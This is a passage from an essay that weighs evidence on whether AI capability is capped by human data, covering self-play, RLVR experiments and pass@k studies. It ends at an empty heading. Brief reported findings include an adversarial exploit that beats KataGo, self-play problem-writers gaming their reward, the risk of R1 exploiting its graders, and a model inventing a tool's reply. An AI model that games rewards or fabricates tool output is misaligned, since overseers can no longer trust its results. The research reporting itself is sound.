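*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why self-play is less reliable when players need to cooperate. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, well-designed self-play converges on a strategy that will not lose on average against any opponent. In games that require cooperation, self-play has no such guarantee, even with unlimited computation. There may be many workable conventions and people use only a few, so self-play can settle on one they don't use. For example, programs that learned to communicate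 only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

An earlier program called DORA shows the difference within a single game. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), it became superhuman at a two-player version without any human data. In the seven-player version, one DORA playing against six programs trained on human data did no better than average, but one of those programs lost by a wide margin against six DORAs. DORA had learned a coherent way to play that differed from how people play.

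Bakhtin and colleagues therefore built Diplodocus, which learns by self-play but pays a price for departing from human behaviour. It chooses its strategy π to maximize

u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

where u is the expected score in the game, τ is the strategy of a network that imitates people, and D measures how far π departs from τ. When λ is very large, the program simply imitates. When it is zero, the program is back to ordinary self-play. During training, Diplodocus assumed that the other players had a range of values of λ, while it played with a low value itself. In effect, it tried to win against opponents who behaved roughly like people.

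The researchers tested the programs in 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had one program and six people, and nobody knew which player was the program. An equal share of the points would be 14.3%. One version of Diplodocus averaged 27% of the points and ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error were about 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament does not establish that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. But the gap between the two programs is too large to be luck.

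Diplomacy programs need human data for a different reason than StarCraft programs did. In StarCraft, human games helped the program find good strategies, and more efficient exploration could in principle replace them. In Diplomacy, how good a move is depends on how people behave, so a program has to learn about people. The same is true of negotiating, teaching or managing a team. A program that understands people can still outplay them, so this need doesn't limit it to human-level ability. But self-play alone won't be enough for much of the work that people do, and practice with real people is slow and expensive.

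### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

Even Go programs far above the human level have not reached a strategy that no opponent can exploit, though in theory self-play should lead to one because Go is a two-player zero-sum game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. During training, the adversary played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

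The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by getting the program to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the weakness: training KataGo on examples of the trick, putting it through nine rounds of attack and defence, and training a program with a different type of network. New adversaries beat all three. After the nine rounds, for example, a new adversary won 81% of its games, although training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may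 never face an opponent that exploits a mistake they all make.

These results suggest that experience makes a system reliable only in the kinds of situations its training covers. They don't suggest that performance is capped at the human level, since KataGo still beats the best professionals in ordinary games. If general-purpose AI has the same limit on its reliability, it could be better than experts on average and still make blunders that a novice would avoid. That would delay its use wherever someone has a reason to look for those blunders.

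### AlphaProof as a bridge to open-ended fields

AlphaProof applied the method to mathematics, which has no opponent and no fixed board. It wrote its proofs in a formal language, so a proof checker could accept or reject each one. By Silver and Sutton's count, it generated about a hundred million proofs, roughly a thousand for each human proof it started from. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AI systems have since proved open research conjectures, so the result now matters mainly as an early sign that practice could work outside games.

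Like Go, formal proof has exact rules and a definite result, but it has no opponent, so suitable problems have to come from somewhere else. The checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem was worth proving. AlphaProof therefore extended the record to a much larger field, but still fits the checkable-only trajectory.

### The conditions for success and whether language models meet them

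The successes and failures point to five conditions that made self-play work. Go, chess and shogi met all of them.

| Condition | Go, chess and shogi | Language models today |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | The rules give the result of every move | Holds for running code and checking formal proofs; fails for laboratories, markets and people |
| Clear reward | A win, a draw or a loss | Holds for mathematics and much of programming; elsewhere, graders are imperfect or human |
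| Cheap attempts | Millions of games in a few days | Holds for short problems; weakens for tasks that take hours, and fails when results take months |
| Two-player zero-sum structure | Self-play supplies a well-matched opponent and, in theory, a strategy that is safe against anyone | Mostly fails; developers have to find suitable tasks, and much useful work involves cooperation |
| Some success from the start | Even random play produces some wins to learn from | Holds for many tasks, because pre-training gives the model a reasonable first attempt |

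The first three conditions tend to occur together, and where they do, language models look a lot like the game programs. A model practising on programming problems has a computer to run its code, tests to score it and the chance to try again within minutes, while a model learning to run a company has nothing equivalent.

AlphaProof made progress without an opponent, so the two-player structure is less essential than it looks. An opponent gives a learner a steady supply of challenges that it can sometimes meet, but people or other models can write those too. Direct experiments are needed to test whether language models can improve without any tasks from humans.

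Language models have an advantage over earlier systems on the last condition. AlphaStar needed human games to make progress, and a language model has in effect read the equivalent for almost every activity that people write about. Silver and Sutton base their reply to the objection that reinforcement learning has only produced specialists on this advantage. They say researchers turned away from reinforcement learning because language models were so much more versatile, and so lost its ability to discover new knowledge. They expect future systems to have both strengths, with human data making them versatile and experience taking them beyond that data.

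The record supports half of this reply. AlphaGo Master, AlphaStar, Diplodocus and AlphaProof all began with human data and then became much better through practice, so combining the two works within a single field. But none of these systems tests whether practice in one field improves performance in another, so they don't settle the main disagreement between the checkable-only and experience-scaling trajectories.

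### How much weight the precedents deserve

The whole record amounts to perhaps two or three independent observations, rather than one for each victory. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero came from the same laboratory and used nearly the same method, so success at chess was much less surprising after success at Go. Researchers also chose these games partly because they had exact rules and clear winners, and failed projects are less likely to lead to famous papers.

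Those observations count moderately against a cap at the level of the best humans. The human-data-capped trajectory allows for superhuman results in a few closed problems, so AlphaZero doesn't refute it. But someone who believed in the cap before 2017 would probably have expected programs that learned without human examples to end up weaker than programs that learned from them, at least in a game that people had studied for thousands of years. If a forecaster thinks the record had an 80% chance of turning out this way under either of the other two trajectories and a 40% chance under the cap, the likelihood ratio is 2. These figures are rough judgements, and a ratio of 3 would also be reasonable.

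Of the other two trajectories, the record slightly favours checkable-only. Nearly all the successes had an exact simulator or checker, and the method did badly the first time it was tried on a game that depends on human conventions. This evidence is weak because these systems began with no general knowledge, so they would probably have stayed narrow under either trajectory. A ratio of about 1.3 in favour of checkable-only seems fair.

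The precedents should also count for less as direct evidence about language models accumulates. They hardly matter any more in mathematics, where proofs of open conjectures provide that evidence. They are still useful in fields where someone has just built a good simulator or a reliable grader. The record suggests that in those fields, a system that can already make a reasonable attempt may pass the best humans soon after large-scale practice begins, and that forecasts with a long pause at the human level are probably too slow.

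## Experiments that take human examples away

AlphaZero learned without human games, but it could only play the game it was trained on. Language models allow a different experiment, in which researchers withhold some human examples from a system trained on a large amount of other human text. They have withheld worked solutions, then problems, then everything written after a certain year, and at least one company wants to use no human text at all.

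### No worked solutions

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment without worked solutions, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers skipped the usual stage of training a base model to imitate experts, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The instructions asked the model only to write its reasoning before its answer. The model earned two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for keeping to the format.

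At each training step, the model wrote sixteen solutions to each of 32 problems. As usual, the update depended on how far each solution's reward was above or below the average of its sixteen, but DeepSeek also divided that difference by the standard deviation of the sixteen rewards. Ignoring the format reward, a correct solution gets +1.73 if four of the sixteen are correct and +3.87 if it is the only one, so a rare success has a large effect on the model.

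Over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million solutions, the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. Taking the most common of its sixteen answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human entrant's. During training, the model's solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives without being shown how. Scores jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length.

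DeepSeek reports that its model did better on mathematics, programming contests and science questions than similar models trained on human demonstrations. Newer models have made its scores unremarkable, but the comparison still matters because, under the human-data-capped trajectory, the model would have been expected to do worse.

People still chose the problems and provided the correct answers or test cases, and the base model had read many worked solutions during pre-training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do without further demonstrations once it has learned from text.

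R1-Zero was also weak at writing and general questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. DeepSeek began training the next version, R1, with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the solutions easier to read but the model slightly worse at solving problems. DeepSeek trained other models to grade R1's answers to open-ended requests, but used those grades in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could teach R1 to exploit the graders' flaws. This fits the checkable-only trajectory, though R1-Zero's poor writing is weak evidence for it, since the model had never practised writing.

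### No human-written problems

A model that practises against itself can still be limited by human data. In an early method called SPIN, a model learns to produce answers that it can't tell apart from human ones. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that this process provably converges to the distribution of the human examples, so the model stops improving once it matches them.

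In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model writes its own problems from short computer programs. Suppose it writes a program that doubles a number and adds 3, and chooses 4 as the input. A computer runs the program and gets 11. The model can then practise predicting the output, finding an input that produces 11, or reconstructing the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. The computer rejects programs that fail to run, are unsafe or give different results on different runs. It also scores the model's answers, and training improves the model at both writing and solving problems. The remaining human input is the base model, the software that runs the programs, and the choice of these three exercises.

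R-Zero (2025) also does without a computer to check the answers. As *SPADE* (2026) describes it, a Challenger and a Solver start as copies of one base model and then train separately. The Challenger is rewarded for writing questions that the Solver answers differently across repeated attempts, which suggests that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard. There is no answer key, so the Solver's most common answer counts as correct.

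Papers on systems like these report strong gains in reasoning over the base models, but R-Zero's gains level off after a few rounds. One likely reason is that when most of the model's answers share a mistake, voting accepts it as correct and training then reinforces it.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) investigated why self-play often breaks down. They varied the solver's reward and the filter that decides which of the model's own problems enter training. A strict filter kept training stable with every reward they tried, even one that only measured whether the solver agreed with itself. Without the filter, none of these rewards kept training stable. Giving the problem-writer access to the true answers made training collapse faster if the solver's reward still depended on self-agreement, because the cleaner problems led the solver more quickly to answers that were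 consistent but wrong. So even if people stop writing the problems, they still have to design a good filter.

Extra computation does not remove the plateau either. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the problem-writer in a long run learns to earn its reward with needlessly complicated problems that don't help the solver. To prevent this, the paper gives the model a third role, the Guide, which scores each invented problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to target problems the solver has not yet solved.

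The researchers tested this on formal proofs. In fewer than 80 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model passed the level where their strongest ordinary RL run was levelling off. After 200 rounds and about 6.3 million generations, it had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts per problem. That comparison favours the small model, which had far more chances to practise, but its continued improvement is the best sign so far that better design can postpone the plateau. The human input includes a base model already specialised in proofs, the proof checker and the target problems. The Guide's standard for what makes a problem natural presumably also comes from human mathematics.

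Most other successors rely on an outside source of truth. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one copy of a model writes questions that take several searches to answer, and another copy looks up the answers, so both depend on the documents they search. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model invent optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, and translate them into a form that specialised software can solve.

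Self-play is harder to keep useful without such a source. The survey reports that when models just talk to each other for many turns, their conversations drift towards the same few patterns whatever the starting topic. *G-Zero* (2026) nevertheless applies self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and the Solver. If a system of this kind kept improving at giving advice or writing essays, that would count against the checkable-only trajectory. People would have to prefer the results in blind comparisons, because the system's own judge might miss the same flaws as the writer.

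### No knowledge after a certain date

A model that generates its own problems has still been trained on modern textbooks. To remove that advantage, some researchers train "vintage" models only on text from before a chosen year. If such a model produces a result that people discovered after that year, it can't have copied the discovery.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed an ambitious version of this test in February 2026. A developer would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version with a 1901 cutoff and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. The cutoff matters a lot because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and his first ideas linking gravity with acceleration.

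No reported attempt has come close. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) recounts, from an article in *Nature*, how the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900. He described physical observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but it usually imitated the language of old physics without connecting the ideas.

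The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe it in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, then trained a second model on modern web text with the same design and the same amount of computation. The modern model scored higher on average, but about half the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

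They then tested whether vintage models could write Python, a programming language from 1991. The models got a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. Their only correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the examples included a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did slightly better.

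It is also difficult to keep later knowledge out of the training data. Talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, although his presidency began in 1933. A model that seemed to derive relativity might have read about it in a misdated book. Prompts can also contain hints, because the people who write them know which observations turned out to matter.

So far, these failures are almost no evidence for or against any of the three trajectories. The largest date-limited model listed in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. A modern model of that size would be very unlikely to produce a new theory of gravity, so failure was expected under all three trajectories and the likelihood ratio is about 1. Larger date-limited models will help only to a point because old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well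 over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a DeepMind researcher, argues that a larger model would fail too. Zahavy distinguishes finding patterns in many observations, deducing consequences from premises, and inventing a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity as a pattern, and he couldn't deduce its premises, because deduction starts from premises. Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly work out the rest, but argues that it has no mechanism for inventing them. One reply is that a system could find premises by trial and error. It would propose many sets, deduce what each implies and discard those that conflict with observation, although there might be too many possible premises for the search to succeed.

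### Skills that people rarely write down

Modern models face a similar gap in human data when they control a robot. People have written a lot about washing dishes, but hardly anyone has described how far each joint must bend to put a plate in a rack.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models controlled it by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

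Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and they got no laundry into the washing machine. The models seem to succeed at tasks they can largely turn into reasoning and geometry, which text covers well, whereas handling a shirt depends more on touch.

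新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a similar split in another simulated test. Four general models beat specialised robot programs at following instructions and understanding space, but trailed one of those programs at actions such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until prompted to hold the handles.

The human input here includes the base model, the simulator, the tasks and the software that connects the model to the robot. That software can matter a lot. In Anthropic's own tests, models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move.

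Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that relative capabilities on its index of robot tests rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. Language models now hold the top two places. These results slightly favour the experience-scaling view over the checkable-only view if the skill carried over from training on other things, but they favour neither if developers have been training their models on robot simulations, which can score attempts automatically.

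### No pre-training

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to go furthest. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised on the deal, gives the company's mission as creating "a superlearner that discovers all knowledge from its own experience". Taken literally, that rules out pre-training on human text. SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Sequoia Capital led the investment, joined by Nvidia, Google and a British government fund. The company does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

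AlphaZero mastered board games without human examples, but a StarCraft program trained through practice alone lost to the game's easiest opponent. Even a system trained without human text would need people to build its environments and define success.

Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues illustrated another difficulty in an experiment that 张 also describes. They gave a model the motions of planets in several simulated solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, incorrect law for each system. But it learned only from observations it was given. A system that could move the planets and compare its predictions with what happened might do better, and Ineffable Intelligence is betting on a similar approach.

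### Results that would strongly favour experience-scaling

Each of these experiments could produce a result that would be surprising unless experience-scaling were true. None has done so yet.

| What people withhold | Human input that remains | Result that would strongly favour experience-scaling | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions after pre-training | Base model, problems, answers and checker | Practice on scored problems also takes unscored work past the best experts | R1-Zero improved greatly at scored problems but remained weak at writing |
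| Problems as well | Base model, filter, and usually a checker | Self-play keeps improving across many fields, including ones without a checker | A guided system kept improving for 200 rounds, in formal proofs only |
| Knowledge after 1911 | Older text, and prompts by people who know the answer | The model derives general relativity without hints or leaked text | A model trained on text from before 1900 made a few suggestive remarks |
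| Demonstrations of physical skills | Base model, tasks, simulator and control software | Practice takes general models past skilled people at many physical tasks | Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 simulated episodes |
| All human text | Simulated worlds and rewards | One system becomes broadly capable from experience alone | Separate superhuman programs for a few games |

R1-Zero should change a forecast the most. If a model trained without worked solutions had an 80% chance of matching human-taught ones in mathematics under either experience-scaling or checkable-only, and a 50% chance under a cap, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 against the cap. A larger ratio would be hard to justify, because even under a cap, practice can make a model reliable at things it could already do. The plateaus in self-play and its dependence on filters and checkers favour checkable-only over experience-scaling by perhaps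 1.3 to 1. That ratio should shrink if guided self-play starts to work outside mathematics, since the plateaus would then look more like an engineering problem than a limit.

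## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only sharpens them

Two explanations could account for how much R1-Zero improved at mathematics through practice. Perhaps the base model could already solve most of the problems occasionally and RL made it reliable, which researchers call sharpening. Or RL may have created abilities that the base model lacked.

Sharpening corresponds only roughly to a trajectory capped by human data, and new abilities only roughly to one that scales with experience. This is because sharpening would limit a model to what its base model can do on a very good attempt, which need not match the best human level. Two of the earlier chess models, for example, outplayed the humans they learned from through sharpening alone.

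### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers test for sharpening by giving both models many tries at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Suppose a base model solves every problem with probability 2%. After RL, it solves 70% of the problems with probability 90% and never solves the rest.

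| Attempts (k) | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 16 | 28% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The RL-trained model solves far more problems than the base model when each gets one attempt, but additional attempts soon stop helping it. The base model has some chance of solving every problem, so it keeps improving and overtakes the RL-trained model at about 60 attempts. This could not happen if RL had raised the success rate on every problem. If the crossover is real, training must have lowered the success rate on some problems, even though it raised the average.

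### The result that started the dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found in almost every test that RL-trained models led when allowed one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds. For mathematics, they compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with RL-trained versions of the same models. They also tested programming and problems that involve pictures. They allowed 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on two small contests. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

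The gap widened with training. In the researchers' own run, 450 steps of RL raised a model's score on new competition problems from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt per problem, but lowered it from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256 attempts. They tried six RL algorithms and found only small differences between them.

The researchers also listed which problems each model had solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the contest used to test R1-Zero, one base model solved 23, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved just one that its base model had not. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

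Unlike RL, distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, raised the score at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning and that current RL does not. They left open whether more training, better exploration or longer interaction with an environment would change this.

### Longer training and a stricter test

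Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that the models in such comparisons had not been trained for long enough. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on problems from several fields, and reported that it solved problems its base model never solved. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) retested both sides' models. Yang points out that researchers had judged crossings by eye. Scores at 100 and 101 attempts come from the same attempts, so a chance dip affects a long stretch of the curve. Yang counted a crossing only when there was statistical evidence that the RL-trained model was ahead at some number of attempts and behind at a larger one.

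Only one of nine public models tested at the usual limits on solution length passed, and it did so narrowly and failed after a correction for multiple tests. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used. The crossings could still be real, because the tests often had little power. For the *ProRL* model, the test would have detected a real deficit of the estimated size only about one time in five.

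The length limit mattered a great deal because base models tend to produce rambling solutions, and a solution that reaches the limit before finishing counts as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit on 31% of attempts and its RL-trained version on 12%. Results for that pair showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

Yang then gave four RL-trained models 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with one of the training sets.

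| RL-trained model | Lead over base model at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Established crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| *ProRL*, 1.5 billion | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The *ProRL* model still shows the crossover despite its long training. Its small deficit combines gains and losses. It solved about 11 problems that its base model had missed in 128 attempts, but never solved 33 that the base model had solved. Training can also have very different effects on problems that were equally hard for the base model. The base model solved two problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

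On the lost problems, the model had usually settled on a particular wrong answer, often one that its base model also favoured. Yang gave the model the opening of a correct solution to nine of these problems. Even with 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning to start from, it reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts. Excluding the lost problems, which made up about 3% of the total, made both crossings disappear. On average, hard problems became easier, which differs from the view that RL improves easy problems at the expense of all the hard ones.

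In a controlled comparison, Yang trained one small model in several ways and allowed up to 4,096 attempts on the hardest of 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained with RL fell behind the base model after roughly 200 attempts, though one of them had led by 23 percentage points at a single attempt. At 4,096 attempts they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, a gap small enough to be chance. A version trained to imitate worked solutions led the base model by only 12 points at one attempt but was still ahead by 24 problems at 4,096. This slightly favours the view that human data limits AI progress, since imitating worked solutions widened the range of problems the model could solve and RL did not.

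### Why models lose problems they could once solve

Other experiments from 2026 suggest that much of the loss comes from the way developers usually run RL. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that made eight attempts at each training problem. If one of the eight is right, the success rate is probably around one in eight, and 256 attempts would then almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions more alike, which may leave it unable to solve some other problems.

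Most of the training was on problems of this kind. On two hard benchmarks, increasing the training from 5 passes through the problems to 20 raised the average score with one attempt from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered the average score with 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number.

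Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With common methods, the model learns nothing from such problems, but this method makes the failed solutions less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. The model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on both hard benchmarks they tried. Given 256 attempts, a model trained with a refined version of the method solved three more of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME than the base model did. It solved about as many as the base model on two larger benchmarks. So RL doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, though it barely widened that range in this experiment.

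*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar balance for ordinary RL. The trained model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, and it newly solved 5.4%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that RL without outside exploration mainly reweights solutions the model already samples. The newly solved problems don't refute this, because the base model might have solved them with more attempts.

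### Practice in mathematics and its effects elsewhere

In the widest comparison, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training lasted 200 steps, and in each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. The researchers also trained a second copy of Qwen3 with 5,000 programming problems added, and further copies to imitate 40,000 worked solutions.

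To measure the range of problems each model could solve, they had it attempt every question 1,024 times. These are some of the scores before and after RL on mathematics alone.

| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18% → 21% | 67% → 60% |
| CodeContests (programming) | Qwen | 20% → 26% | 63% → 64% |
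| BoxNet (planning) | Qwen | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |
| BoxNet (planning) | Gemma | 9% → 7% | 16% → 30% |

The AIME rows are weak evidence. Qwen's opposite results on the two contests depend on four questions, and three of those depend on one to three correct answers in 1,024. The BoxNet rows are stronger evidence. BoxNet puzzles require a model to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. Gemma failed one puzzle in all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it 749 times afterward, though the training covered only mathematics. Its overall single-attempt score fell because it became less reliable on puzzles it could already solve.

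Cheng and colleagues also had another language model sort 16 of Qwen's solutions per question, before and after RL, by main idea. The average number of different approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as expected if RL sharpens existing abilities. But 12.7% of the solutions after RL used an approach absent from the earlier 16. In one programming task, all 16 earlier solutions compared every pair of positions, whereas 11 of the later ones used a much faster binary search. Sixteen solutions are a small sample, however, and Qwen's pre-training data surely included binary search, so the model may have learned when to use the method rather than the method itself.

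They explain the results with a mathematical model in which RL changes how often a system picks each strategy from a fixed library. If training favours a strategy that was rarely used but is correct for another task, the system starts solving problems in that task that it used to miss. If training suppresses a strategy that the other task needs, the system loses the ability to do that task. The model shows that a system can solve a wider range of problems without new strategies, but it can't rule out that RL creates them, because it assumes the library is fixed.

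Transfer to other fields was uneven. After practising mathematics, Qwen improved on 8 of 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on only 4. Qwen's score rose from 54% to 66% on a planning test and from 29% to 35% on a programming test, but fell from 31% to 23% at calling software tools. In one case it made the correct call, then made up the tool's reply and kept making calls. Imitation did more damage. Qwen got worse on 10 of the 14 tests and Gemma on all of them.

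This is weak evidence either way on whether practice on checkable problems improves uncheckable work. Skills carried over, but not reliably, and all 14 tests had automatic scores of some kind.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues checked whether early results could predict later ones. They fitted two curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 steps, where C is the computation used so far and R₀ the score before training:

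R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C / C₀)

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₁ / C)ᴮ)

The first curve rises by the same amount each time computation doubles. The second bends towards a ceiling, A. Both fitted the first 200 steps about equally well. The researchers then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the first curve, while the run that included programming flattened like the second. Predictions were fairly accurate for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

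The fitted ceilings deserve little trust. The second curve for the run trained only on mathematics levels off at 36% on the 2024 AIME, but a run from the same base model that also trained on programming had already reached 46% by step 200. Forecasters shouldn't treat a ceiling fitted to one training run as the limit of what a base model can achieve with further training.

### What pass@k can and cannot measure

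Guessing can produce high scores when a model gets many attempts at each question. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of the questions. On a test with four options per question, it would reach 99% in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen such a test, GPQA-Diamond, and the untrained model scored 100% with 1,024 attempts, which is almost no evidence of how much science it knows.

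Guessing doesn't explain all the crossings. Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved, and most of those problems had at least one properly reasoned solution. For one base model on a set of school-level problems, 24 out of 25 did. Yue and colleagues also found crossings in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the unit tests.

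Contamination could also favour the base models. If a problem and its solution were in the pre-training text, the base model may occasionally reproduce the solution, in which case RL can't add the ability to solve that problem. Yang removed problems that overlapped with RL training data, but outsiders can't check all of a base model's pre-training text. The clearest gains in the range of solvable problems came from BoxNet, a puzzle that is probably rarer in pre-training text than contest mathematics.

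All these models are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. In Yang's main test, only the two smallest of the four models crossed, but four models are too few to establish a trend. Most of the training was also brief and consisted of single answers to short problems. Yang notes that nobody has settled whether crossings occur when models use tools or work through many steps with feedback, the kind of experience Silver and Sutton have in mind.

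It is hard to define when a base model is "able" to solve a problem. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would produce any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their base models succeeded within 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That reply is fair for the problems they tested, but it doesn't cover a solution that appears once in a billion attempts.

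In the earlier example of a proof, the base model gets each decision right half the time, so with 30 decisions it succeeds about once in a billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each decision to 98%, the model finds the proof more than half the time. RL has only sharpened choices that the base model already made half the time. But at 10,000 tokens per attempt, a billion attempts would take ten trillion tokens, roughly as much text as developers use to pre-train a large model, so for practical purposes the trained model has an ability that the base model lacked. Ordinary RL could not produce this ability by training on the proof itself, because of the exploration problem described earlier, but it might by training on easier problems that require the same decisions.

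None of these experiments could detect such a case. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.3%. The test therefore can't distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a billion or zero.

### How far to move a forecast

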